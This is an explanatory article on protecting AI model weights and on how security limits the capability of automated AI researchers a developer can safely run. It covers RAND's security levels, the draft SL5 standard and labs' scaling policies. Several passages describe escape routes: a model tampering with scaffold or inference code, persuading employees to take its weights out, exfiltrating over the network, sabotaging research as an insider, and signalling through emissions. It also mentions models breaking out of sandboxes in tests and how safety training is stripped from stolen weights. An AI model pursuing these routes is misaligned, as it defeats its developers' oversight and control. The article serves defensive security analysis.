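# Model weight security and the capability limit for safe automated AI research

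## What an AI researcher's weights are, and how a developer could lose them

Model weight security is the protection of trained AI models against unauthorised copying. A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. The older worry is that a competitor or a foreign intelligence service will steal the weights. A newer worry is that a model will copy itself out of the network it works in. AI developers increasingly give AI research to their own models, and a model good enough at software and experiments to do that work may also be good enough to find a way out.

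An automated AI researcher is a model, run as one or many agents, that does AI research tasks with little human help. A more capable model is more useful, but an escaped or stolen copy of it is also more harmful. Each developer therefore faces a capability limit, which is the highest capability at which it can run such researchers internally while keeping the risk under a stated tolerance. The dispute is over whether better protection of the weights, and of the computers around them, raises that limit.

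### The file

RAND, an American research organisation, uses "weights" to mean all the parameters, which are numbers, that a model learns in training. A computer produces the next piece of text by passing the text so far through a long series of multiplications and additions with these numbers. The program that does the arithmetic is small by comparison, and open-source versions exist, so most of what a developer has paid for is in the weights. Training them can take a data centre and months of work, but copying them is no harder than copying any other large file.

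The effects of safety training are stored in the same file, so whoever takes the weights can undo them. Jeffrey Ladish, who helped build Anthropic's information security team and later directed Palisade Research, described an example to Daniel Filan in *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024). His group took Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, and trained it further on examples of such requests with answers. Removing the refusals from the 13-billion-parameter version cost a couple of hundred dollars and left its ability to follow instructions intact. The 70-billion version cost no more. Ladish explained that safety training mostly teaches a model not to use knowledge that it still has, so a modest number of examples in the other direction bring the old behaviour back. That explanation is general, though the models his group tested are now small and old. He also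 expects thieves to want the safeguards removed, because safeguards reduce performance somewhat and a group that stole its model because it was behind will want that performance.

### One research task, machine by machine

Suppose an employee of an AI company asks the company's best model to find out whether a small language model learns faster if its training data are reordered. Redwood Research's *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research* describes three kinds of machine that would do this work.

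The request goes first to a scaffold server, which runs an ordinary program. The program keeps the record of the task and assembles a prompt from the employee's question, standing instructions and any documents that seem relevant. It sends the prompt to the inference server, the machine that holds the weights and the specialised chips. The inference server computes a response and returns it as text that the scaffold can parse. The text includes a command, such as an instruction to run a training script.

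So far only text has moved between two computers. The scaffold can check the command before acting on it, for instance by querying a weaker model that the developer trusts more. Depending on the answer, it carries out the command, flags it for a human or discards it. If it carries out the command, the scaffold sends the script to the sandbox, an isolated computing environment that runs the model's code and is meant to stop that code from reaching other systems. (Redwood Research calls this machine the execution server.) According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company uses virtual computers in the cloud as sandboxes and switches off their internet access for some tasks. The script trains the small model, and the results go back to the scaffold, which sends the inference server a new, longer prompt that includes them. This repeats until the model declares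 the task finished or cannot get further. The whole loop is usually called an "agent".

Running on its weights doesn't give a model access to them, because the inference program reads the weight file and outputs only text. Redwood Research gives the example of a Claude agent that executes commands on somebody's laptop while its weights are in Anthropic's data centre. That agent is no better placed to steal the weights than any outside hacker.

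Redwood Research expects even careless developers to keep these machines apart, because it is convenient. One inference service can batch requests from the whole company, and one scaffold service can direct many sandboxes. Anthropic's experience fits this. *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic first put the task record, scaffold and sandbox of its hosted agents in a single container, then separated them because failures were hard to diagnose. Security was another reason. Code written by the model ran next to access credentials, so an attacker who slipped instructions into the model's input only had to get the model to read its own surroundings to obtain the credentials. Anthropic moved them to where the sandbox cannot reach them. But this is only indirect evidence about how Anthropic guards the weights on its research machines, because the hosted agents are a customer product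 and the engineers were protecting credentials.

Outsiders mostly have to guess whether a model's weights have left its developer's servers. In summer 2026, after OpenAI models had broken out of their sandboxes during security tests, the post *But have the weights left the server* called on OpenAI to show that no copy was running elsewhere. Several commenters replied that the weights were almost certainly on separate, better guarded machines, though one of them added that this was only an assumption.

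AI research also makes the separation harder to maintain than most work does. Some experiments modify a large model or examine its internals, which probably requires having the weights in the sandbox. A developer can monitor every query that an agent sends to a shared inference server, but an agent with its own copy of the weights can by default use them without restriction. An automated researcher may also write the code that the scaffold and inference servers run. Redwood Research thinks that tampering with this code is probably a model's best way to escape without an employee's help.

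### What a theft or an escape takes

Weight theft means people taking a model's weights, whether they are outside hackers, spies or insiders. Self-exfiltration means a model copying its own weights to computers its developer does not control. The two can overlap, because a person inside or outside the company might instruct a model to copy itself out, as Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, pointed out in *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023). In both cases, the thief or the model has to reach the weights, move them out, find hardware and keep the copy running, but which steps are hard differs between the two.

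**Reaching the weights.** An outside hacker has to break in, but an insider may already have access, so the number of people with access matters a good deal. Ladish told Filan that Meta let researchers download the first Llama model on request, and that somebody leaked the weights publicly within a couple of weeks. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with its partner Microsoft and gave everybody else access through an interface (quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*).

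A model starts from the sandbox. If the weights are there too, it already has access to them. If not, it can attack the inference server over the network, or submit code that, once deployed, makes the inference server send the weights to the scaffold and from there to the internet. In two of the three paths Leike lists, the model persuades an employee to take the weights out or tricks one into doing it. Hardened servers do little to stop an employee who has legitimate access and has been persuaded to help.

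Redwood Research thinks the simplest way of moving the weights out, sending them over the network, is easy to stop. Inference servers don't need to open connections to the outside world, and even a sandbox with internet access has no obvious need for enough bandwidth to send a file this large. Readers of *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research* were less sure. One pointed out that the rule against outgoing connections might be in a configuration file in a code repository that the agents can reach. This objection is fair, and it is strongest for automated researchers, because their job includes changing code. A human thief, unlike a model, could also walk out with the weights on a drive.

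**Finding hardware.** Developers seldom publish the size of their leading models, so take a round figure of one trillion parameters and store each in one byte, a common degree of compression:

$$10^{12}\ \text{parameters} \times 1\ \text{byte} = 10^{12}\ \text{bytes} = 1\ \text{TB}$$

To run at a useful speed, the weights have to fit in the memory of the accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic. Nvidia's H200 has 141 GB, and a standard server holds eight of them, for a total of 1,128 GB. The model fits, with about 128 GB left over for the text it is working on. At two bytes per parameter, it would need two such servers. So a thief could run a stolen copy of a very large model on a machine that companies rent out by the hour, without needing a data centre. A state that steals weights will already have such machines. A model that steals its own weights would have to rent one or break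 into one, and would first need somewhere to send the file. Redwood Research considers finding a destination a small obstacle in itself, since most computers have no outside server ready to receive a giant upload.

**Keeping the copy running.** A thief with money and a building can do this more easily than an escaped model, which has to pay for computing time or keep stealing it, and avoid being noticed. Researchers have measured how well models do at parts of this. Leike expected a model to find running a copy easier than getting its weights out, because many more people could run a copied model than could get one out of a well-defended company.

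### Why the place where a model runs matters

Leike argues that self-exfiltration is the key question about misaligned models, and his argument depends on how he defines control. He considers a model under a developer's control if the developer can take it down, restrict access to it, move it to another server or delete it. He proposed that, for the near future, a good test is whether the model runs on the developer's own servers. A model that passes this test can still do harm, but the developer can stop it after noticing the harm, which limits any further harm.

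Once a copy is outside the developer's systems, that bound disappears. Even if the developer knows where the copy is, it may have to ask the owner of the machines to shut it down, and the owner may not answer. Leike thought an escape would probably be impossible to reverse, because copies are so easy to make and so hard to find. He concluded that developers should provide evidence that a model is aligned well enough not to make a serious attempt to copy itself out, but only if the model is able to do so.

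Whether a model can copy its own weights out of a company depends on the company's security as well as on the model. Leike therefore wanted developers to track capability against their own security, and to test models on persuading the company's real engineers and on finding flaws in its real software. This is an early form of the idea that security could raise the capability limit, since a model that could copy its weights out of a badly defended company might be unable to do so at a well defended one. He also saw a drawback in that a model must be more capable to get past tighter security, and can therefore do more damage once it has.

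He expected the damage to be moderate. He thought an escaped model would probably fall behind, because competing at the frontier takes a great many chips and world-class research skill, and that it might settle into some niche, quite possibly criminal, that paid for its computing. The hardware calculation above partly supports this view, since one server can keep a copy running but is nowhere near enough to train a successor. The rest of his argument is weaker for an automated AI researcher, because it has the research skill. Such a copy would still be short of chips, though less so if the people who took it owned a data centre.

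Leike's test also has a gap, which he partly acknowledged by limiting the test to the near future. Developers can stop a model on their own servers only if they notice what it is doing, and a model could run there without authorisation, which Redwood Research calls a rogue internal deployment.

### Why run such models at all

A developer could avoid all of this by leaving AI research to humans. But there is a commercial reason to use AI, since a company whose models speed up its research gets better models sooner. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Joe Carlsmith gives a safety reason. He describes two feedback loops. In one, capable models speed up the research that makes models more capable. In the other, models that people can use safely speed up safety work, which lets people safely use the next, more capable models. If fast AI labour drives the first loop while the second depends on human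 researchers, and nobody slows the first, models soon become more capable than people can control.

The safety work he has in mind is broad. Models could design and run alignment experiments, build tests of dangerous abilities, or watch other models' reasoning for signs of cheating. They could also write software that is provably free of certain flaws, which would make it harder for any model to copy itself out of the developer's systems.

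Carlsmith uses the term "sweet spot" for the range of capability in which this labour is both worth having and safe to use. Models in this range are capable enough to improve safety radically, if people can get the work out of them, but the countermeasures in place leave them no more than a trivial chance of disempowering humanity. He calls the range above this the "spicy zone", where models could disempower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to. A developer's capability limit may well be lower than the top of the sweet spot, because a company can base its risk tolerance on disasters much smaller than human disempowerment.

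Carlsmith acknowledges that the range may not exist. Models might become able to overpower the people controlling them before they become good enough to help, or developers might pass through the range too quickly to use it. Models might also sabotage safety work specifically, without humans catching it. As Carlsmith understands it, the leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing AI safety group, believes alignment must wait for humans with enhanced abilities. He replies that it would be foolish to give up on AI labour before making a serious attempt to use it. This is a judgement about where the burden of proof lies, and he does not measure how wide the range is.

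A commenter on the essay objected that what a developer could safely run if it did everything right is different from what it can safely run with the staff and habits it actually has. Carlsmith replied that he knew of such complications and had chosen a simple picture. The objection still holds, so a capability limit worked out only from a diagram of servers will probably be too high.

However, the upper end of the range depends on the countermeasures as much as on the models, and Carlsmith says that better countermeasures widen the range. Guarding the weights is one of these countermeasures. Can guarding them better raise the upper end enough for a developer to run more capable AI researchers than it otherwise could?

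## The case that stronger security permits more capable AI researchers

People who think stronger security permits more capable AI researchers argue that a system is only secure against particular attackers, since a defence that stops a petty criminal may not stop a spy agency. As models become more capable, their weights attract stronger attackers, and the models themselves get better at escaping. If a developer strengthens its defences at the same pace, the chance of losing the weights need not rise. On this view, the capability limit is partly under the developer's control.

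Much of the discussion uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). The report lists ways of stealing weights, sorts attackers into five classes and describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class. It does not specify which models need which level, but the scale is meant to give developers and governments common terms for debating that.

### Five classes of attacker

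RAND's team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The classes they settled on describe single operations, so one intelligence agency may run many operations of the fourth class and a few of the fifth. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report on protecting methods and know-how, reprint the definitions:

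| Class | Roughly comparable to | Time | Budget up to | What the attackers start with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Their own hacking tools and servers | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for an insider, legitimate access | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
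| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills | A year | $10 million | State resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access from decades of work | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

RAND puts insiders in the same class as criminal gangs because it thinks robust protection against either costs about the same, though the measures only partly overlap. The top states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a valuable company should expect to be the target of one. Even those states rarely run OC5 operations.

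### Thirty-eight ways to the weights

RAND lists 38 attack vectors (techniques that bring a thief closer to the weights) in nine categories. Most real thefts would combine several vectors.

| Category | Vectors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacking software that its owner has not updated; using flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about ("zero-days") |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee out of a password; cracking it |
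| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A deliberate backdoor in an encryption product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a second, less protected copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | A prompt that makes the server run the attacker's code; training an imitation on the model's outputs |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reading the electromagnetic signals that a machine gives off |
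| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planting a device; an armed break-in; a military takeover |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with equipment or code that the developer buys in |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes; extortion; getting a spy hired |

The experts rated, from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker was to succeed in a single operation using each attack vector against an average technology company. They gave eight vectors the lowest score for the three weaker classes and a higher score for states. A company that prepares only for criminals therefore has no reason to guard against those eight, and will be vulnerable to them if a state targets it.

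RAND says its scores may well be too low. Skilled intruders often go unnoticed for years, and national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public.

Extra protection in one category doesn't make up for a gap in another. A developer could have excellent software security and still lose the weights to a bribed technician, or to someone who finds a forgotten backup. This is why each security level is a long list of measures from every category.

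### What each level adds

Each of RAND's security levels corresponds to a class of attackers. RAND mostly placed each measure at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it stops, then adjusted the lists with the experts. Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below it.

SL1 should stop amateurs. A company can meet most of its requirements by using a modern cloud provider and following ordinary good practice: multi-factor authentication, fairly regular updates, a log of who touches sensitive data, and only the access each employee's job requires. SL2, which should stop most professional but opportunistic attacks, requires the same kind of measures, applied without gaps. The developer keeps weights only on servers, encrypts them whenever they move, tracks every copy and hires outsiders to test its defences. SL2's threat model excludes insiders,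 whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

At SL3 the developer has to assume that an attacker may be an employee or have an employee's access. The developer therefore reduces the number of people who can reach the weights. Those who still have access work through a narrow software interface that makes copying hard, and sensitive operations need more than one person's approval. The developer also sets decoys for intruders and pays an elite outside team to try to break in, with access to the designs and code. An attacker should face two independent layers of security.

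SL4 is meant to defend against the standard operations of states. Because these attackers may have many zero-days, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points at this level. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. The developer also uses confidential computing, in which a processor decrypts data only inside a protected area of the chip, so someone who controls the rest of the server cannot read it. Sandboxes run only applications on a strict approved list. The developer tests employees' integrity, vets its investors and maintains four independent layers of security.

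Under SL5, the weights, except those in production use, are on a network with no connection to the outside world, in rooms where nobody works unsupervised. The developer mathematically verifies key hardware and adds noise and delays to keep power use and timing from leaking information. It writes its own software or gets it from an extremely reliable source. The service stays down if repairing a critical fault would require plugging in an outside device. The security has eight independent layers.

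RAND defines the lower security levels as systems that "can likely thwart" their attackers, but SL5 only as a system that could plausibly be claimed to stop most top-priority state operations. The experts agreed closely on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3's measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The levels are therefore a rough midpoint of expert opinion and aren't derived from measured rates of theft.

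In 2024 RAND also wrote that SL5 was not yet achievable. Its August 2026 report, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, revises this for data centres that only run trained models. The report says a developer could now build one to SL5 with proven technologies, including devices that let data through in only one direction. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because few other users could accept its limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted entry. Fixed software is a serious obstacle for an automated AI researcher, whose work is largely changing software. The design therefore shows that a developer could protect a model while it answers questions, which is only part of what a research organisation needs.

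### A standard written for automated research

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, has taken on the rest. Its members are security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives the group's reasoning: a safe future depends on strong security and containment, and on the default path developers will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. The group wants American developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within months of deciding to.

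Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They name a company approaching fully automated AI research as a primary user. They argue that by that stage a leading model is valuable more for the research it does internally than for what customers pay, and that rival states have strong reasons to steal it or to stop others from having it. The draft supplements the catalogue of security controls from NIST, the American standards agency. NIST (2026) scheduled talks on the draft and on an SL3 standard from RAND for a July workshop.

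The draft covers only measures that take years to arrange. It centres on a network with no external connections, which may span several buildings. This network contains weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks that hold every machine handling the protected weights, whether for training, inference or examining a model's internals. Enclaves run only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed, and nobody may program in them interactively.

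An automated researcher runs its experiments away from the inference server, in a sandbox on the wider network where unreviewed code may run with few privileges. This design adds physical barriers to the separation of inference server and sandbox that Redwood Research described.

Experiments that need the weights are harder to accommodate. They have to run inside the enclave, so each piece of code must be tested and signed first. The draft still allows these experiments, but they take longer.

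A physical cap on outgoing data is meant to keep the weights in the enclave even if every other measure fails and nobody notices the attempted theft. Each enclave is in a single building, and larger transfers between enclaves travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might make training one model across several sites infeasible, and they list the problem as unsolved.

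The buildings follow American rules for rooms where officials handle intelligence secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows, and staff enter through a pair of interlocking doors. Wireless devices are forbidden. Shielding at the perimeter stops electromagnetic signals, and the racks in an enclave have their own shielding. The shielding is mainly meant to stop spies, but Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might send secret messages by varying its machine's emissions.

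They also ask for chips that are not yet on sale. An accelerator in an enclave should prove its identity, run only signed code, encrypt what it sends to other chips, resist tampering and prevent its host server from accessing its memory. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for part of this, and manufacturers generally don't design against physical attacks. Because designing a chip takes years, a developer that wants these features has to request them long before it needs them.

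Staff fall into five sensitivity tiers. Everybody fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances, and the company interviews both the candidates for the top two tiers and their referees. Only people in the highest tier may enter the protected areas unescorted, and at least two of them must be present. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to keep out a state's agents, and say governments may have to help.

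#### The model as an insider

Thiergart and colleagues call a misaligned or compromised model "a distinct form of insider threat", because it might sabotage research or copy itself out. They say defences against state attackers largely cover this threat too, and their draft contains no measures specifically for misaligned models, though later versions probably will.

The claimed overlap is convincing for self-exfiltration. A cap on outgoing data works the same way whether a spy or a model is sending the file, and a rule that two people must approve any operation on the weights also stops a model from acting alone. The overlap is much smaller for sabotage. A company handles human insiders largely through background checks, interviews and the threat of punishment, and it is unclear what could replace these for a model. The model also has inside access by design, because its job is to write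 code all day.

Outsiders could exploit this position by planting text or training data that changes how the model behaves. Under the draft, all external data therefore goes to a separate staging area for screening. Thiergart and colleagues admit that current screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

### The argument in premises

Neither RAND nor the Task Force sets out a formal argument that security raises the capability limit. Their reasoning fits one, however:

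1. The chance that a developer loses a model's weights depends on how able the attackers are compared with the developer's security.
2. A model that tries to escape is more able the more skilled it is, and skill at AI research includes much of what an escape takes, such as writing software and finding faults in it.
3. People who try to steal a model put in more effort the more its weights are worth, and a more capable model is worth more.
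4. At any fixed level of security there is therefore a capability above which escape is too likely, and another above which theft is too likely. A developer has to stay below both.
5. Better security lowers the chance of loss by either route at any given capability, and so raises both of these limits.

It follows that better security raises the capability limit, which is the lower of the two:

$$C_{\text{limit}} = \min(C_{\text{escape}},\ C_{\text{theft}})$$

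Escape and theft need separate limits because the two risks grow for different reasons. Training a better model makes the model itself more capable of escaping. It doesn't make a foreign intelligence service better at stealing weights, but the service may decide to spend more on trying. In RAND's terms, the weights would move from the many targets that merit an OC4 operation to the few that merit an OC5 operation, and the budget for stealing them would rise from $10 million to $1 billion. A state can make that decision in a week, so the risk of theft may rise suddenly, while the risk of escape rises more gradually.

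Model weights attract thieves because running a stolen copy costs far less than training a model. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, one of RAND's authors, says GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million to train, while running a large language model usually costs less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (about 750 words). For the price of training GPT-4, a thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens. These figures are for 2023 models, but the same incentive applies to newer ones.

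But weights are also easier to guard than most secrets. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, for which the think tank interviewed or consulted 21 security experts, points out that nobody can memorise a file of several terabytes or pass it on in conversation. An engineer can remember a training method, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat protecting such methods as a further task on top of protecting weights. Weights are the most tempting thing to steal, and their size supports the view that stronger security can raise the capability limit.

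The argument is weakest in assuming that better security raises both limits, because many measures help with only one. For example, vetting engineers makes theft harder but does little about a model that submits bad code, while a stronger sandbox won't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. Weight enclaves and caps on outgoing data help against both theft and a misbehaving model, so developers have good reason to fund them first.

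### How much a tenfold improvement would buy

The size of the gain depends on how fast the risk grows. The numbers in the following illustration are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose that the yearly chance of losing the weights is $p_0$ for today's best model and doubles with every $d$ months of capability progress. For a model $t$ months more advanced, the chance is

$$p(t) = p_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

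as long as it stays small. Now let the developer improve its security so that the chance falls by a factor of $k$ at every capability. It can then let the model advance until the doublings have used up the improvement, which takes

$$\text{gain} = d \cdot \log_2 k$$

months of progress. For a tenfold cut and a doubling every four months, the gain is $4 \times \log_2 10 = 4 \times 3.3$, or about 13 months. The developer could run a model 13 months more advanced than before at the same yearly chance of losing it. Neither today's chance nor the developer's tolerance affects the result. A second tenfold cut would buy another 13 months.

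If the risk doubles every two months, the same tenfold cut offsets less than seven months of growth. A developer could easily face this rate even if the attackers don't change. Suppose the chance of a loss and the harm a lost copy could do each double every four months. Expected harm, which is the chance multiplied by the harm, then doubles every two months. A developer that states its tolerance as expected harm should use the faster rate.

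The gain also shrinks if protective layers fail together. RAND asks for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each of eight layers stopped nine attacks in ten regardless of the others, one attack in a hundred million would get through all of them. Real systems let more through because their layers share weaknesses. One administrator may have the keys to several layers, or they may all run on the same faulty chip.

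What matters about a new layer is how many of the attacks that have already beaten the old layers will beat the new one too. If it is one in ten, the layer cuts the chance of loss tenfold. If it is half of them, the layer only halves the chance:

| Attacks past the old layers that also beat the new one | Cut in the chance of loss | Gain if risk doubles every 4 months | Gain if risk doubles every 2 months |
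|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10-fold | 13.3 months | 6.6 months |
| 3 in 10 | 3.3-fold | 6.9 months | 3.5 months |
| 5 in 10 | 2-fold | 4 months | 2 months |

Thiergart and colleagues try to keep this share low by requiring, for example, two encryption devices from different manufacturers on every link between buildings, so that one manufacturer's mistake does not expose the traffic. But if one corrupt executive can switch off eight layers of security, those layers protect against that executive no better than a single layer would.

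The example so far has a single chance of loss. If escape and theft have separate chances, the effect of better security depends on which one it reduces. Suppose a developer tolerates a 2% yearly chance of each, and both chances double with every 4 months of progress. For today's model, the yearly chance is 1% for theft and 0.25% for escape. Theft reaches 2% after one doubling, or 4 months of progress, and escape after three, or 12 months. Theft therefore sets the capability limit, at 4 months of progress beyond today's model.

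A tenfold improvement against escape alone would then achieve nothing, because theft would still stop the developer at 4 months. A tenfold improvement against theft alone would move the theft limit to about 17 months, but escape would stop the developer at 12, so the gain would be 8 months instead of 13. Only an improvement against both gives the full 13. (A developer that set its tolerance for the two chances added together would get a somewhat lower limit in each case.)

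Smooth doubling is the most doubtful assumption here, especially for theft. If a state makes stealing the weights a priority, the chance of theft could rise tenfold at once and eliminate the 13 months.

### Does a tenfold research speed-up call for SL5?

Some people tie the required security level to how much the models speed up research. In an online discussion of a proposed safety plan, one commenter complained that the plan said too little about security. The commenter wrote that a developer strongly needs SL5 to protect its weights once AI makes AI research ten times faster. Soon afterwards, the commenter argued, the developer needs equally strong protection for its algorithmic secrets and against unauthorised use of its own machines. For instance, a foreign state could run the developer's model on those machines to design weapons. The commenter thought that companies were not on track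 to meet these needs and expected a scramble.

"Ten times faster" could mean that AI software improves ten times as fast, or only that the labour going into it is worth ten times as much. In the second case, a shortage of chips or some other constraint might still keep progress slow, and the commenter allowed that fully state-proof security might then matter less. The commenter would still have wanted SL5, because a tenfold gain in labour is already extreme.

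A second commenter, who had worked in formal security, replied that state-proof security doesn't exist. The commenter added that documents defining security levels tend to treat security as enforcing a policy, and that even perfect enforcement doesn't help if the policy omits something.

The first commenter dropped the word "fully" and defined "state-proof" as an 80 to 90% chance that one of China's top few cyberattacks of the year would fail to steal the weights within two years. The commenter said that SL5 roughly met this standard, but that developers might soon need stronger security because a state might make an unprecedented effort.

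This made the objector only slightly less pessimistic. The objector still thought it unreasonable to expect to protect a constantly used file against such an operation for two years. The objector also said that RAND had left out several standard spying techniques, and that companies would never accept the isolation or the supply chain rules. In the objector's experience, clients who hear what real protection requires refuse it, then install something much weaker and call it equivalent. Asked for a better strategy, the objector leaned towards limiting the damage after a theft, but doubted that companies would do that either, since they would have to admit that their defences will probably fail.

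Under this definition, SL5 leaves a 10 to 20% chance of theft over two years, or about 5 to 11% a year. A developer that tolerates 1% a year would need to cut that risk a further five- to tenfold before running a model that draws this kind of attack. So even by its defender's account, SL5 may be too weak for a ten-times researcher, which fits the commenter's remark that something stronger should soon follow.

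Perfect security doesn't exist, but this does little to weaken the argument in premises, which needs only a lower chance of loss. The objector's doubts about how much the measures achieve are more serious. If all of SL5 only halved the chance of theft, it would gain 4 months in the example above. RAND's own experts disagreed just as widely about the measures' effect.

The prediction that no company will adopt such measures is harder to judge. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's head of security and a deputy head of security at Anthropic among their contributors, so the companies are at least taking part. But according to the acknowledgements, contributors do not necessarily endorse the draft, and none of them has promised to build what it describes.

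## Developers' rules that tie permitted work to security

Three leading developers have adopted the idea behind SL5 in their own rules, which require better protection for a more capable model before work on it may continue, though no company has promised to build SL5. Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) counts it as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The companies wrote the policies as if-then commitments. If a model has a specified dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, which may include protection of the weights.

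An automated AI researcher works inside the company, so a rule that applies only at release doesn't limit it. The three frameworks differ in how far they cover internal use and what the developer must do if its security isn't good enough. The table compares them at their thresholds for AI research and hacking. For Google DeepMind, it describes the Frontier Safety Framework as it stood in 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
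|---|---|---|---|
| AI research threshold | Models could replace the whole research staff, or AI has doubled the pace of AI progress | Fully automated AI research ("Critical") | Models could replace any AI research team at Google |
| Security at that threshold | Roughly SL4, as a recommendation to the whole industry | Safeguards in place during development | Roughly SL4, as a recommendation |
| Cyber threshold | None | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help ("Critical") | Substantial help with high-impact attacks |
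| Security at that threshold | None stated | Safeguards in place during development | Roughly SL2, as a recommendation |
| Internal use | Covered, mainly through published risk reports | Covered at Critical; at the lower "High" level, safeguards are due before release | Covered for large-scale use in AI research |
| If security falls short | Anthropic promises delay only in certain competitive situations | Development pauses until safeguards exist | A hold on the work is one possible response |

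Google DeepMind followed RAND's scale most closely. It recommended security of about SL3 for its earlier research threshold, which covered models that speed up AI progress well beyond the historical rate. But it warned that such measures achieve much less if other developers don't adopt them, and Anthropic has since based its own policy on the same concern.

### Anthropic's rewrite

Until February 2026, Anthropic made security a condition of AI development. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable, which it grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The research organisation GovAI recounts in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach the next level and the measures for that level weren't ready.

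Even under the old policy, Anthropic thought the main danger from models able to automate entry-level AI research was sabotage inside the company, which does not require anyone to steal the weights. It gave this as one reason for its decision in May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that research threshold, but added that ruling it out confidently was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company liked (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, the company replaced the whole policy and dropped the promise to pause.

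The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), gives competition as the reason. If one developer paused while others kept training models with weak protection, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. When Anthropic announced the rewrite, it also cited slow government action and the difficulty of telling when a model has crossed a threshold, which left it with a weak case for asking others to stop. It added that one company might be unable to build the strongest protections alone, and quoted RAND's 2024 judgement, since partly revised, that SL5 was "currently not possible".

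The argument from competition is stronger for theft than for escape. A spy agency that wants a leading model can steal it from the worst-protected developer, so SL4 at one company may do very little to protect the world. But an escaped copy of Anthropic's model would be an additional danger, however badly its rivals guard their models.

Version 3.4 sets the threshold for automated research high. Anthropic will consider it crossed if its models could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It will also consider it crossed if progress in AI has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to speed up further. Doubling is a lot to ask, because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, a developer in an ordinary year uses three times as much computing as the year before and makes its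 methods three times as efficient, so its effective scale grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would fit two such years into one:

$$(3 \times 3)^2 = 81$$

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other causes slow it down equally. A company could therefore have automated researchers doing most of its work and still be below the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier thresholds with lighter requirements might be sensible, but has not set any.

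Anthropic recommends that any developer in the industry that reaches the threshold be able to argue strongly that even a team backed by a leading state could not do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. That would probably require about SL4. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, up to the chief executive, and the possibility that the models themselves have dangerous goals. Anthropic itself plans to research unconventional forms of security, log all critical AI development, use AI systems to search the logs for signs of trouble, and report publicly on the results.

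Under its policy, Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a model past the threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Anthropic does not promise to delay if a careless competitor is close behind. Whether poor security stops the work therefore depends on competitors' progress and safety measures, which is very different from a capability limit set by a tolerance for risk. Since April the policy has also stated that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

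### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI kept a rule in its *Preparedness Framework* that can stop development. The framework tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, each with a High and a Critical threshold. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI must secure a model that reaches High before deploying it, and a model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development.

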